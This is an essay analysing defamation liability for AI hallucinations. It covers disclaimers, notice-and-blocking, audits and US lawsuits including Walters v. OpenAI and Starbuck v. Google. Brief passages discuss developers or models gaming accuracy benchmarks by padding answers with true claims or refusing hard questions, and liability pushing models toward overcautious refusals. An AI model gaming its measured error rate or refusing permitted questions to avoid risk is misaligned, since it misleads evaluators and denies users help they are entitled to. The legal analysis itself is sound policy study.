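In a response to Volokh on The Volokh Conspiracy, the tort scholar John Goldberg describes an applicant who loses a job because the employer's AI query produced a defamatory hallucination. Goldberg thinks a private person who could prove this would have a strong claim, which supports the view that legal pressure survives. But the employer in this example has little reason to check the answer. Suppose the false answer costs the applicant $50,000 but the employer only $1,000, because the next-best candidate is nearly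 as good. If one answer in 10,000 contains such a falsehood, the employer's expected loss is ten cents per answer, so a $1 check isn't worth making.

A sensible employer would check only the answers that contain an accusation. If one answer in a hundred does, there are 100,000 such answers, and 1,000 of them are false. The employer's expected loss per accusing answer is $10, which justifies a $1 check but not one that takes as long as Riehl's. Selective checking improves the case for warnings considerably, as long as the check is quick.

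The law can also give users a reason to check. Calvert expects the Walters ruling to push journalists towards verifying what a chatbot tells them, since anyone who publishes its falsehoods may face a lawsuit. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves propose that defamation law leave "breathing space" for hallucinations, provided developers warn users about the risk and keep search records for a limited time to help victims prove their case. They would treat users who negligently spread a falsehood like careless journalists. That would encourage people to check a chatbot's claims before publishing them, but it would not give the same reason to an employer who rejects an applicant over such a claim without publishing it.

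Even a careful user needs a source to check a claim against. The technology writer Glyn Moody points out on Techdirt that a made-up statement comes with no reference links. In the Munich case, Google's AI Overview did link to sources, but none of them connected the publishers with the misconduct it described or denied such a connection.

Riehl had the same difficulty. He searched for reports of the embezzlement and found none, then looked up the case number and found an unrelated lawsuit. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its brief that he testified to suspecting, at one point, that ChatGPT had found a different lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. A call to the head of the Second Amendment Foundation settled the matter, but Riehl sat on the foundation's board, and few people who ask a chatbot about a stranger could make such a call.

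### Refusals, withdrawals and prices

Developers facing liability for every error can stop their models from answering instead of improving them or paying for the errors. Goldman (2024) argues more broadly in *Generative AI Is Doomed* that light regulation let the internet flourish in the 1990s and that strong regulation will stifle generative AI.

The concern became more concrete on 28 May 2026, when a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview and granted an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, and Google said it would appeal. Moody sees the judgment as a big problem for Google because no developer can guarantee that every answer is correct. Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, which would be "messy, but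 doable", but a chatbot has little to offer without its answers. Some developers might leave any country whose courts took the same line.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders accept much of this prediction in Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026). Companies might not be able to run AI lawyers or doctors at a profit if they were liable for those systems' output. "We're OK with this outcome," they write. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and excusing it when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them.

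Schneier and Sanders cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews and calculate that, at more than five trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. They also expect most of the errors to be harmless, so liability for damaging falsehoods would cover only a small share of them. The Munich order is also narrower than feared. It bars particular claims about particular publishers, who had first sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and blocking a known falsehood costs much less than paying for every unknown one.

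Losing a service is good or bad for society depending on whether users value its answers more than the harm they do. In the example, each answer about a named person does $5 of expected harm. If users value such answers at $2, society is better off when liability leads a developer to withdraw them. If users value them at $8, each answer is worth $3 more than the harm it does, but a developer that earned ten cents per answer and had to pay for all the harm would still withdraw the service. The fix would not prevent this, because it would cost $1 per answer and still leave $2.50 in harm.

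Liability therefore gives developers an accurate price signal only if they can charge close to what their answers are worth, which is doubtful for a free chatbot. But the $5 applies to answers about named people, and most questions to a chatbot carry no such risk. A developer could refuse questions about obscure private individuals and keep answering the rest, so strict liability is more likely to cause overcautious refusals than to end the whole service.

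## The case for letting a warning count only under conditions

A court can take a middle position on disclaimers, giving one weight only if it gave useful information and the developer did not use it in place of an improvement it could reasonably have made. Product liability law in many US states has a similar rule that a warning does not excuse a danger a reasonable redesign would have removed. Some consumer statutes also forbid certain waivers.

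Under a conditional rule, how much of the harm the developer pays for depends on what it does. In the running example, a developer that did too little would face the full $50 million, so it would be willing to spend money to keep its protection. How much that spending improves accuracy depends on the condition.

### Warnings about particular answers

A warning is most useful when it separates doubtful answers from sound ones. Suppose again that ten million answers about named people include 1,000 damaging falsehoods, each causing $50,000 of harm. If the model flags 100,000 answers as doubtful, including 800 of the falsehoods, each flagged answer carries $400 of expected harm. That justifies a $45 check, which is what Riehl's might have cost. An unflagged answer carries about $1 of expected harm. With a blanket disclaimer, users can't tell the two groups apart and have only the average of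 $5 per answer to go on, which is too low to justify the check.

If courts gave weight only to the flags, the developer would still owe $10 million for the 200 falsehoods it failed to flag. It could reduce that sum by making fewer errors or by getting better at recognising them, and both would improve factual reliability.

The obvious way around this condition is to flag everything. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021), a proposal for truthfulness standards that predates ChatGPT, would allow a model to make any claim as long as it expressed suitable doubt. The paper acknowledges that caveats might then surround every answer and be ignored, as almost all customers ignore terms of service. It replies that people see terms of service once but would see the caveats constantly, find them irritating and prefer models that used fewer. That is plausible for hedges inside answers, but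 much less so for a small line under the chat box, which few people would find irritating. A court applying this condition would therefore have to ask what proportion of answers carried the flag. It would also have to assume that people respond to flags, which researchers have tested in experiments.

Even a specific warning may do little to protect a third party. As Volokh argues, admitting doubt about an accusation does not by itself excuse publishing it, and an employer who reads a hedged accusation may reject the applicant anyway. When a model accuses a named person, a hedge is probably a reason to reduce the developer's liability, but a poor reason to eliminate it.

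Warnings also get lost when someone copies an answer. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) describes how Reuben Binns, an Oxford professor, found a clickbait website quoting him about AI replacing a Harry Potter actor. He did not recall speaking to the site, which wrongly said he was at Cambridge, and he suspects that a language model wrote the quotation. If so, no warning in the model's answer would have reached the website's readers.

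### Losing protection after a complaint

Another condition is that the developer's protection ends once someone tells it about a particular falsehood. Volokh developed this idea, which he calls notice-and-blocking, in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. When a company designs a model, nobody there is likely to know it will defame a particular person. This changes when a man Volokh calls R.R. reports that the model is attributing invented quotations about him to real publications and describing a federal prosecution that never happened. An employee can check both points with a few searches.

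The company can then add a filter that checks the model's answers against a table of known false assertions before users see them. If the company doesn't act fairly promptly and the model repeats the story, that is actual malice, so even a public figure could win.

Volokh compares the developer to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once someone has told it what the book contains. He also cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton*, in which the US Supreme Court found actual malice after nobody at a newspaper had listened to tapes that supported the plaintiff. The filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences, but the law would require only reasonable steps. Volokh would make the developer prove that blocking was infeasible, which he thinks would be hard for one whose model can do well on the bar exam.

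Later proposals use similar reasoning. *Defamation by AI* (2026) would increase developers' liability once they have been notified of specific false outputs, and would judge deployers by a negligence standard that depends on context. Lidsky and Daves would treat developers that warned users and kept search records as distributors of information, such as bookshops. Lidsky's views may carry extra weight because she is helping to write the American Law Institute's new Restatement on defamation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025).

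Notice gives the developer a strong reason to act, but only on the reported falsehood. If blocking it costs $500 and ignoring the complaint risks a $50,000 claim, the developer will block it. If 20 of the 1,000 victims find out and complain, the developer spends $10,000 on blocking and owes nothing for the other 980 falsehoods, so liability gives it no reason to pay for the $10 million fix. A notice duty alone therefore removes almost as much pressure as a disclaimer that always works.

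Volokh avoids this result by allowing negligence claims, so a private person could still sue over careless design without having complained first. Lidsky and Daves's proposal is more generous to developers. Developers treated as distributors would presumably not be liable until they had reason to know of the particular falsehood, and a general warning would help them qualify as distributors.

### Blocked names and false complaints

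Volokh's filter is meant to block a false assertion, but blocking the person's name is easier. ChatGPT told people that the privacy advocate Alexander Hanff was dead, and when he asked OpenAI to erase his data, the company reportedly filtered his name, according to Binns and Edwards. Other names have also stopped ChatGPT from answering. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* notes that many people share one of them, "David Mayer". A name filter blocks true statements along with the false one, and it can still miss statements that describe the person without using the name.

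Binns and Edwards see more promise in changing the model itself, either by making it "unlearn" particular documents or by editing the facts it has stored. Both methods can make other answers worse, and Binns and Edwards expect a model's performance to degrade significantly if hundreds of thousands of people ask to be forgotten. Google received about three million comparable requests for its search engine in five years.

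The duty itself creates an incentive to block too much, because a developer is liable if its model repeats a falsehood after notice but usually not if it suppresses a truth. A man with a real fraud conviction could exploit this by reporting the conviction as a fabrication. Copyright law's takedown system has had the same problem. The law has provisions against false notices, but EFF (2025), a digital rights group, reports that some courts require proof that the sender knew the notice was false, which is very hard to provide.

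Volokh limits the duty to investigate by excluding genuine disputes. He is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate when a credible source made the accusation and the accused denies it. The duty would mainly cover errors an employee can check, such as quotations that don't appear anywhere.

Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a think tank, proposes a narrower test in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). A developer would be exposed to a claim only if:

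- the model invented the accusation instead of repeating someone else's;
- the user did not ask for it or suggest it;
- the developer received a complaint giving the exact prompt and output, and explaining why the claim was false;
- the claimant suffered actual harm;
- the developer then failed to act within a reasonable time.

Requiring a detailed complaint makes false complaints easier to detect, and the rule about users stops people from baiting a model into libel so that they can sue. But a job applicant who hears second-hand that a chatbot called her a thief cannot quote the prompt in her complaint. The search records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep could help her if developers had to search them on request.

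Purnell would add this test to Section 230, the US statute that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, and assumes the shield covers most of what chatbots write. Binns and Edwards describe a scholarly consensus against that assumption, because the model itself generates the answers to users' prompts. If the consensus is right, Purnell's test would take away claims that victims can bring today.

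### Protection for tested or audited models

Some legislators would offer developers protection in return for disclosure or an outside audit. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would make developers immune from civil claims over errors when licensed professionals use their models to serve clients. The developer would have to publish the model's governing instructions and a model card, a technical document covering the model's training data, test results and limitations, and give professionals clear documentation of known failure modes. Immunity would not cover recklessness, or harm caused by failing to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure mode.

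A doctor or lawyer would learn far more from these documents than from "can make mistakes", and would have a professional duty to the client who might be harmed. But the bill sets no maximum error rate, so a developer could publish dismal results and keep its immunity. The 30-day limit also runs from the discovery of a failure, which gives developers a reason not to search too hard for failures. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

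State proposals rely more on audits. Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, private organisations would have certified developers and audited how they managed risks. Certification would have given developers a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Those categories do not include damage to reputation. The bill stalled in 2025, and its backers told Axios (*Bill spotlight*, 2025) that a new version would change the type of legal protection. The legislature passed SB 813 on 30 August 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

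An Ohio proposal would give developers that completed verification a presumption in their favour in court, though claimants could try to rebut it, Citizen Portal reports. Fathom, which promotes these bills, says Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. Audits give developers a reason to improve whatever the auditor examines, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether the auditor tests answers or only reads the developer's procedures.

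A measured error rate would be a firmer condition. Suppose the law protected any developer whose model produced no more than 500 damaging falsehoods in the ten million answers. For a developer otherwise facing full liability, the $10 million fix would save $50 million instead of $25 million, because it would also remove liability for the 500 falsehoods that remained. The next $10 million fix would prevent another $12.5 million of harm, but it would save nothing in liability and bring in only $3 million of business, so the developer would not make it until someone lowered the threshold.

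Setting the threshold is difficult because error rates depend on what the test counts. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on 510 contracts. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest error rate on clauses the models had correctly detected, at 50.9%, compared with 51.8% to 56.5% for the others. When fabrications were also counted, it had the highest rate, at 65.5%, compared with 62.4% to 63.7% for the others. A legal limit of 51% on the first measure would have protected only Gemini, while a limit of 65% on the second would have protected every model except Gemini.

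The choice of test questions matters too. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, and another in which general-purpose models did so at least 58% of the time. Some of that gap may come from differences in the questions. A model that earned its developer protection by answering easy questions could still be unreliable about obscure people.

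Developers could also game a benchmark. Evans and colleagues point out that if the score is falsehoods divided by total claims, a model can improve it by adding obviously true claims. A model could also lower its error rate by refusing difficult questions, so the test would have to measure usefulness as well. And an average can hide a terrible falsehood among minor slips. Their suggested remedy is to give each statement an accuracy score between 0 and 1 and count its error as

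(1 − accuracy)^a

where a higher value of a gives more weight to severe falsehoods. With a = 1, ten statements scoring 0.9 count as much as one outright falsehood. With a = 2, they count a tenth as much.

Measuring rare errors requires large tests. If a model produces one damaging falsehood per 10,000 answers, an evaluator would have to check about a million answers to find 100, which would cost $1 million at $1 per check. The test questions would also have to resemble what people actually ask. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest examining some real conversations after release, with users' consent, and allowing people to challenge individual statements.

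### Errors that other models would have avoided

Evans and colleagues would ask whether a particular falsehood was avoidable. They call a statement a negligent falsehood if it was unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. Evaluators would first judge the statement using everything known about the subject, including evidence that emerged later. They would then compare the model with others, for example by checking whether similar models make the same claim in the same situation.

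Alternatively, the evaluators and a group of benchmark models could each score the statement's accuracy, and the statement would count as negligent only if both scores fell below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the evaluators give an accusation of embezzlement 0.01. The accusation is negligent if the benchmark models give it 0.1, but not if they give it 0.8, because the technology of the time would have made the same mistake.

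The capability of the developer's own model does not affect the result, since otherwise a company could escape responsibility by releasing a weak one. The developer would also be responsible for failing to give the model information it should have had, so a model without web search might fail the test if a search would have exposed the falsehood.

Under this standard, a developer's liability depends partly on its rivals. Once other models avoid an error, a developer whose model still makes it becomes liable, so developers have no fixed threshold at which they can stop improving. The standard works poorly for errors that every model makes. If no company works on fabrications about private people, none of those fabrications looks negligent by comparison. Evaluators could train their own model to show what was possible, but Evans and colleagues admit that doing this in many fields could be expensive.

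Volokh found an easier way to look for avoidable errors. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he describes asking ChatGPT for law professors convicted of crimes. The answer named a professor and mentioned allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more detail, the next answer denied that there had been any such allegations. Volokh argues that if a model can correct an error when prompted again, a reasonable design might make it recheck accusations before showing them. The developer would have to test the recheck, because it would be little help if the model also withdrew true statements. But a developer that had skipped an easy and effective recheck could not rely on its disclaimer.

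Courts may not need new legislation to apply a standard like this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that existing defamation law already makes a developer liable when a defective design leads to defamatory output. Binns and Edwards want to go further, because individual lawsuits compensate particular victims but do little to prevent further falsehoods. They propose a public duty, modelled on environmental law, to take reasonable care against hallucinations. It would bind deployers as well as developers, and could cover false answers that don't harm anyone enough for them to sue.

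Holding developers liable for avoidable errors can also reduce the number of useful answers their models give. Volokh notes in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* that a newspaper reporter can usually tell whether a story concerns a public official, but a model may not be able to. A developer worried about negligence claims from private people might therefore restrict its model's answers about politicians too.

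Any such standard also needs someone to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues worry that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda. They would have evaluators keep many judgements provisional and publish as much of their reasoning as possible. On contested questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, they suggest penalising only overconfident answers. The danger is smaller for a claim like the one that Mark Walters embezzled money, because a court hearing a defamation case may have to decide whether it is true anyway.

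## How US courts have treated disclaimers in defamation cases

US judges have so far applied ordinary defamation law to false AI answers, without a special rule for disclaimers. A Georgia court gave real weight to OpenAI's warnings when it decided a case after both sides had gathered evidence. Judges in Delaware and Illinois have refused to dismiss cases before that stage on the basis of Google's disclaimers.

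Much of the difference comes from timing. A defendant's first chance to end a lawsuit is usually a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, in a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. By then a developer can prove who saw its warning, while at the motion to dismiss it often has only its own claim that people saw it.

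| Case | What the AI product stated | Latest known step, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | A radio host embezzled money | OpenAI won on 19 May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | An activist had a criminal record and faced accusations of sexual assault | Judge refused to dismiss on 24 July 2026 |
| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | An author was serving life for murder | Part of the claim survived in September 2026; Keene amended it on 14 October |
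| Wolf River Electric v. Google (Minnesota) | The state was suing a solar company | Returned to state court in January 2026 |
| Starbuck v. Meta (Delaware) | The same activist joined the Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Battle v. Microsoft (federal court, Maryland) | A man had waged war on the United States | On hold for private arbitration |

### Three grounds in Walters v. OpenAI

Fred Riehl was unusually well placed to spot the false story about Mark Walters. He edited a gun-rights news site, had been friends with Walters for more than a decade, and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. He also had the complaint and had read the foundation's press release about the lawsuit.

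According to the conversation log in OpenAI's brief, ChatGPT first told Riehl that it could not open his link to the complaint. When he entered the link again, it gave him a summary in which an unnamed treasurer had embezzled the foundation's money. On his third attempt, ChatGPT identified the treasurer as Walters and then, at Riehl's request, wrote out a paragraph of the supposed complaint.

Riehl knew that Walters had never been treasurer and had no part in the foundation's finances, and he published nothing. The next day, he and Walters both entered the exact same prompts but could not reproduce the error. Walters sued in June 2023 without first telling OpenAI about the mistake.

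The case survived a motion to dismiss, but the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024) is a single page and gives no reasons. Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, which the law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes in *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*.

On the first issue, meaning, Cason concluded that a reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating actual facts about Walters. The reasons included OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT's two specific warnings, about the link and about its knowledge cutoff. Cason also relied on Riehl's past experience of fictional answers and his admission that he had not believed this one.

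Part of this reasoning is questionable. In the passage quoted on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason wrote that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". But someone who tries to verify a statement has normally understood it as a claim of fact. People often doubt rumours too, and as Volokh points out, libel law still holds those who repeat them liable. The finding that Riehl did not believe the story is firmer, but it concerns only one reader's state of mind.

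The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Cason rejected his argument that releasing an error-prone model is negligent in itself, which left him with no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. He also did not rebut OpenAI's expert, Jules White.

The court therefore found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, citing its "industry-leading efforts" and its "robust and recurrent warnings", as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). An opposing expert could have made it much harder for OpenAI to win on this ground, for example by testifying about the cost of Volokh's proposal that models recheck accusations before showing them. A jury might then have had to choose between the two experts.

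Even proof of negligence would not have been enough, because Cason held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, and so had to show actual malice. Walters had admitted that his radio programme drew 1.2 million listeners in each 15-minute segment. Cason found, as quoted by AEI, "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false, and knowing that the model sometimes erred did not count as actual malice.

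The third ground, damages, did not depend on the warnings. Walters testified that he had not been harmed, and he had told friends that the case was bringing him "massive publicity". The law often presumes harm when someone falsely accuses a person of a crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted the presumption. Walters could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction and had not shown actual malice.

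OpenAI would therefore have won this case without displaying any warnings. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2025), fairly reported that Cason had adopted "all our arguments", beginning with the one about warnings. But a developer deciding how much to spend on accuracy would be unwise to assume that its disclaimer would protect it against a claimant with real losses and an expert witness.

The ruling's reasoning about readers may also become less persuasive over time. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, suggests that as AI becomes more trusted, it will be harder to say that users don't take its answers as fact. ChatGPT has also changed. A version with web search would be less likely to tell Riehl that it could not open a link or that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began, so a similar fabrication today might come without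 those warnings. As models improve, people have more reason to believe them, so a blanket disclaimer should help developers less in court.

After the ruling, Walters's lawyer said they were considering their options, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. The Delaware judge who discussed the case in July 2026 did not mention an appeal.

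### What Google could not prove in Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). A Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned errors in Bard that the company had dealt with in 2023, but Starbuck is suing over 22 statements that all date from August to October 2025. They include false claims that he committed sexual assault, had criminal convictions and took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

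In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court rejected all three of Google's arguments for dismissal. Google cited its disclaimers in two of those arguments, which contested publication and actual malice.

Starbuck's complaint did not mention any disclaimers, and Google had not supplied them as an exhibit. Google asked Judge Adams to take judicial notice of them, which means accepting a fact without the usual proof because nobody can reasonably dispute it. Adams declined because the court did not know how the disclaimers were worded in 2025, how prominent they were, or whether they had appeared to the people who asked about Starbuck.

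These gaps matter because Starbuck's complaint covers several Google products, and a notice in one chatbot proves little about what users of another saw. To benefit from a disclaimer, Google will have to show that the people who read the specific answers at issue also saw the disclaimer. It may well be able to do so once it knows who those readers were, but a general practice of warning users was not enough.

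Google also relied on the Walters decision. Adams found it of little help, partly because Cason had ruled after discovery, when the parties knew what Riehl had seen and thought. The two states' laws also differ. Riehl's disbelief counted heavily against Walters in Georgia, but Delaware requires proof only that a recipient would understand the statement's defamatory meaning, not that anyone believed it. If a disclaimer leads a reader to disbelieve a statement, that disbelief can therefore defeat a claim in Georgia but not necessarily in Delaware.

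Starbuck says some readers took the answers seriously. One woman asked him whether the assault allegations were real, and another person told him they believed he had been at the Capitol riot. He does not name either person, which his lawyer conceded could become a problem later.

Starbuck's earlier complaints may prove more important than the disclaimers. He alerted Google publicly in December 2023, when Bard linked him to a white supremacist, and corresponded with an employee about it. He posted another complaint in February 2024. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 he sent written notices that reached Google's legal department. All 22 statements came after those notices.

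A claimant has to trace actual malice to the people responsible for the publication, and this requirement gave OpenAI one of its best defences against Walters. An earlier complaint to the company can help a claimant identify someone responsible who knew about the falsehood. Judge Adams reasoned that the notices to Google might have listed the same falsehoods and reached staff who could stop them, and that Google might still have done nothing. Google objected that its lawyers were not in charge of its models' output, but the judge was unwilling to assume that without evidence.

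All of this is only possible, but in Delaware a claim needs only to be possible to survive a motion to dismiss, a lower standard than in federal court. Adams had not seen the notices. The low standard also let in some very weak allegations. Starbuck claims that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having a bias deliberately engineered to damage people like him. The AI probably made up both statements, since a chatbot normally has no record of other users' conversations and little information about its developers' motives. Google pointed out the irony of Starbuck trusting the AI on this point while calling it a habitual source of falsehoods. The judge replied, in effect, that discovery would settle the matter.

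Google's remaining argument was that Tennessee law applies, because Starbuck lives there, and requires proof of actual damage. Adams found Starbuck's account of emotional distress, including his fear of an attack on his family, sufficient at this stage under either state's law. Walters had lost partly because he claimed no harm, and a claimant who describes real distress avoids that problem without having to show lost business.

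The judge did not decide whether Google is liable. For the purposes of the motion, Google accepted that an AI answer can be defamatory, so the judge did not rule on that either.

### The author who was supposedly in prison for life

Mealey's reported that Google relied on its disclaimers in an Illinois case in January 2026. The case appears to be James Keene's. Keene is an author who went undercover in prison for the FBI to befriend Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, a story Apple TV dramatised in the series *Black Bird*.

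Google's AI Overviews seem to have confused the two men. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that in May 2025 the Overviews described him as serving a life sentence without parole and cited Wikipedia. A later answer added that he had murdered three women. The complaint says the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the kind.

Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed in September 2026. Google had pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described its overviews as starting points for research. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, which he could not resolve on a motion to dismiss. The dispute is realistic given the Irish Examiner's findings about hidden health disclaimers in AI Overviews.

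The ruling was only a partial success for Keene because Durkin treated him as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice. His lawyers are trying to prove it by showing that Google knew the statements were false. The amended complaint says that he complained twice in May 2025 and again after another false statement in June, and that Google apologised in private and blamed an unknown error. Yet on 15 June 2026, an overview again stated that he was serving life without parole, this time naming a prison town in North Carolina.

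Some of the newer statements in the complaint are weaker grounds for a lawsuit. Keene objects to an overview that called him a former drug-dealing "kingpin" and to others that mentioned guns. He has written a memoir about going to prison for drug dealing, so those objections concern details. The repeated claim about a life sentence is much more serious. If the allegation is accurate, Google failed to block a false statement that one employee could have checked in minutes, even after three complaints and with a lawsuit pending.

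Google had not answered the amended complaint by mid-October. The amount at stake is unclear, because the demand is for at least $2.5 million on the first page and for what looks like $250 million in a later paragraph.

The Walters case gives an idea of what it costs to defend a claim that survives a motion to dismiss. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms on OpenAI's side and suspected that at least two of them charged more than $2,000 an hour. At that rate, 500 hours cost $1 million. Suppose a developer faces ten defamation suits a year and its disclaimer eventually defeats all of them. If it wins each one at the dismissal stage for $100,000, an accuracy improvement that halves the number of suits saves it $500,000. If each win requires discovery and costs $1 million, the same improvement saves $5 million.

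In the running example, that $5 million saving and the $6 million of extra business would together justify the $10 million accuracy fix, although the developer pays no damages. But ten suits a year is a lot. Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River Electric all sued Google in 2025, and at three suits a year the saving would be $1.5 million, which is too little to change the decision. Disclaimers have not removed the pressure of legal costs, but so far that pressure is probably modest for companies of Google's size.

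### Readers who acted on the answer

Walters and Keene both have public careers, and in the Walters case the only known reader did not believe the story. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer with 200 employees, has a different kind of claim. According to Haynes Boone, it sued Google in March 2025 after an AI Overview stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The overview linked to several websites, but according to Volokh, the company alleges in its complaint that none of them reported such a lawsuit.

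The company alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of what they read. If it can prove this, it will have the financial losses that Walters lacked. A customer shopping for solar panels also has no copy of an attorney general's complaint to compare with the overview, and a row of links makes the claim look already checked. The links could help Google too, by showing that readers had a quick way to check the claim. But a customer who followed them and found nothing to support it might assume the linked page was out of date, or choose another installer.

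Cancelled contracts would count against any argument by Google that readers don't take AI Overviews as fact. They would not be conclusive, because a court asks how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and Google could argue that these customers were careless. That argument is harder to make about a group of customers than about one person.

Wolf River may have to prove negligence rather than actual malice, because a regional business that has not sought a role in a public debate has a good case for being a private figure. Under a negligence standard, the court would have to examine what Google did to prevent false accusations, and Wolf River could call an expert, which Walters did not do. A federal judge returned the case to state court in January 2026 without deciding the effect of the disclaimer.

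Spill's *Large Libel Models Strike Again* quotes a complaint in which a man named Murray makes similar allegations against Google. He says that Google's AI falsely linked him to sex crimes and that clients left him. The mother of the people who cleaned his home allegedly barred them from going there and spread the story around town. He also says that some people refused to believe his denials because of what they had learned from Google. These are one side's claims, but they describe readers who either missed the warning or were not swayed by it. They also show how a falsehood can spread by word of mouth to people who never saw the AI's output.

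### What settlements and arbitration hide

Starbuck's first lawsuit was against Meta, whose chatbot had placed him at the Capitol riot. He filed it in Delaware in April 2025, and the two sides settled four months later. So no judge ruled on whether Meta's warnings gave it a defence, and the public never learned what the company knew about the error or how hard it would have been to prevent.

Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft after Bing confused him with a man of nearly the same name who was convicted of crimes that included levying war against the United States. Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge and jury. The court agreed and put the lawsuit on hold, which took the dispute out of public view. When Haynes Boone reviewed the docket, it did not show whether the arbitration had finished.

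The Battle case suggests that terms of use can affect people who took no part in the conversation that harmed them. Arbitration normally requires the claimant's agreement, but a person defamed by Microsoft's chatbot may already have given up the right to a public trial by accepting an arbitration clause as a Microsoft customer. Since the largest developers have hundreds of millions of customers, this could apply to many of the people their models describe. The clause does not excuse the falsehood, but it keeps the evidence private and means that a win for one claimant does little to help the next.

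Much of what outsiders know about disclaimers in practice comes from the Walters court file. The court sealed part of that file in November 2024. A technology law clinic at New York University asked the court to unseal it, neither side objected, and the judge agreed in *Order Unsealing Records* (2025). Riehl's testimony about which warnings he saw and how he understood them is the kind of evidence that a settlement or arbitration would usually keep from other claimants and researchers.

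Because some cases settle privately, court rulings probably also give a skewed view of the law. A company has good reason to settle a claim that it might lose and to fight one that it expects to win. Walters had suffered no harm and called no opposing expert, and the only person who read the false story recognized it as false, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI took his case to judgment. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how such cases typically end. A settlement can also reflect legal costs or a wish to avoid publicity, so the Meta agreement does not prove that Meta thought its disclaimer was worthless.

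A large settlement can push the developer towards greater accuracy even if the amount is confidential, because it knows what it paid. But its competitors don't learn how much an inaccurate model can cost, as they would from a public judgment.

### The points US law has and has not settled

All of these rulings come from trial courts, and none binds courts in other states. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that a developer is not liable merely for releasing a model it knew would sometimes be wrong. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* in 1974, the US Supreme Court has required some degree of fault in defamation cases, at least on matters of public concern, and Cason's refusal to impose strict liability fits that rule. Claimants will have to show what the developer should have done differently, or what it knew.

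Courts have not decided how much weight a blanket disclaimer carries with an ordinary reader. Cason considered only an unusually well-informed reader. Adams and Durkin did not reach the question because they could not tell what anyone had seen. A judge could still hold that the disclaimer under the chat box is enough by itself. Most defamation claims against developers would then fail on the question of what the output meant, however careless the developer had been. The cases Volokh cites about rumours and newspapers suggest that the disclaimer would not be enough.

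The weight courts give disclaimers may also vary by state. A developer offers much the same model everywhere, so it can't easily take more care with claimants in Delaware than with those in Georgia. If a few large states gave disclaimers little weight, developers could end up changing their models for the whole country. But claimants can't simply get the most favorable law by choosing where to sue. Starbuck sued in Delaware, but Google argues that Tennessee law applies, and Adams has not yet had to decide which state's law governs.

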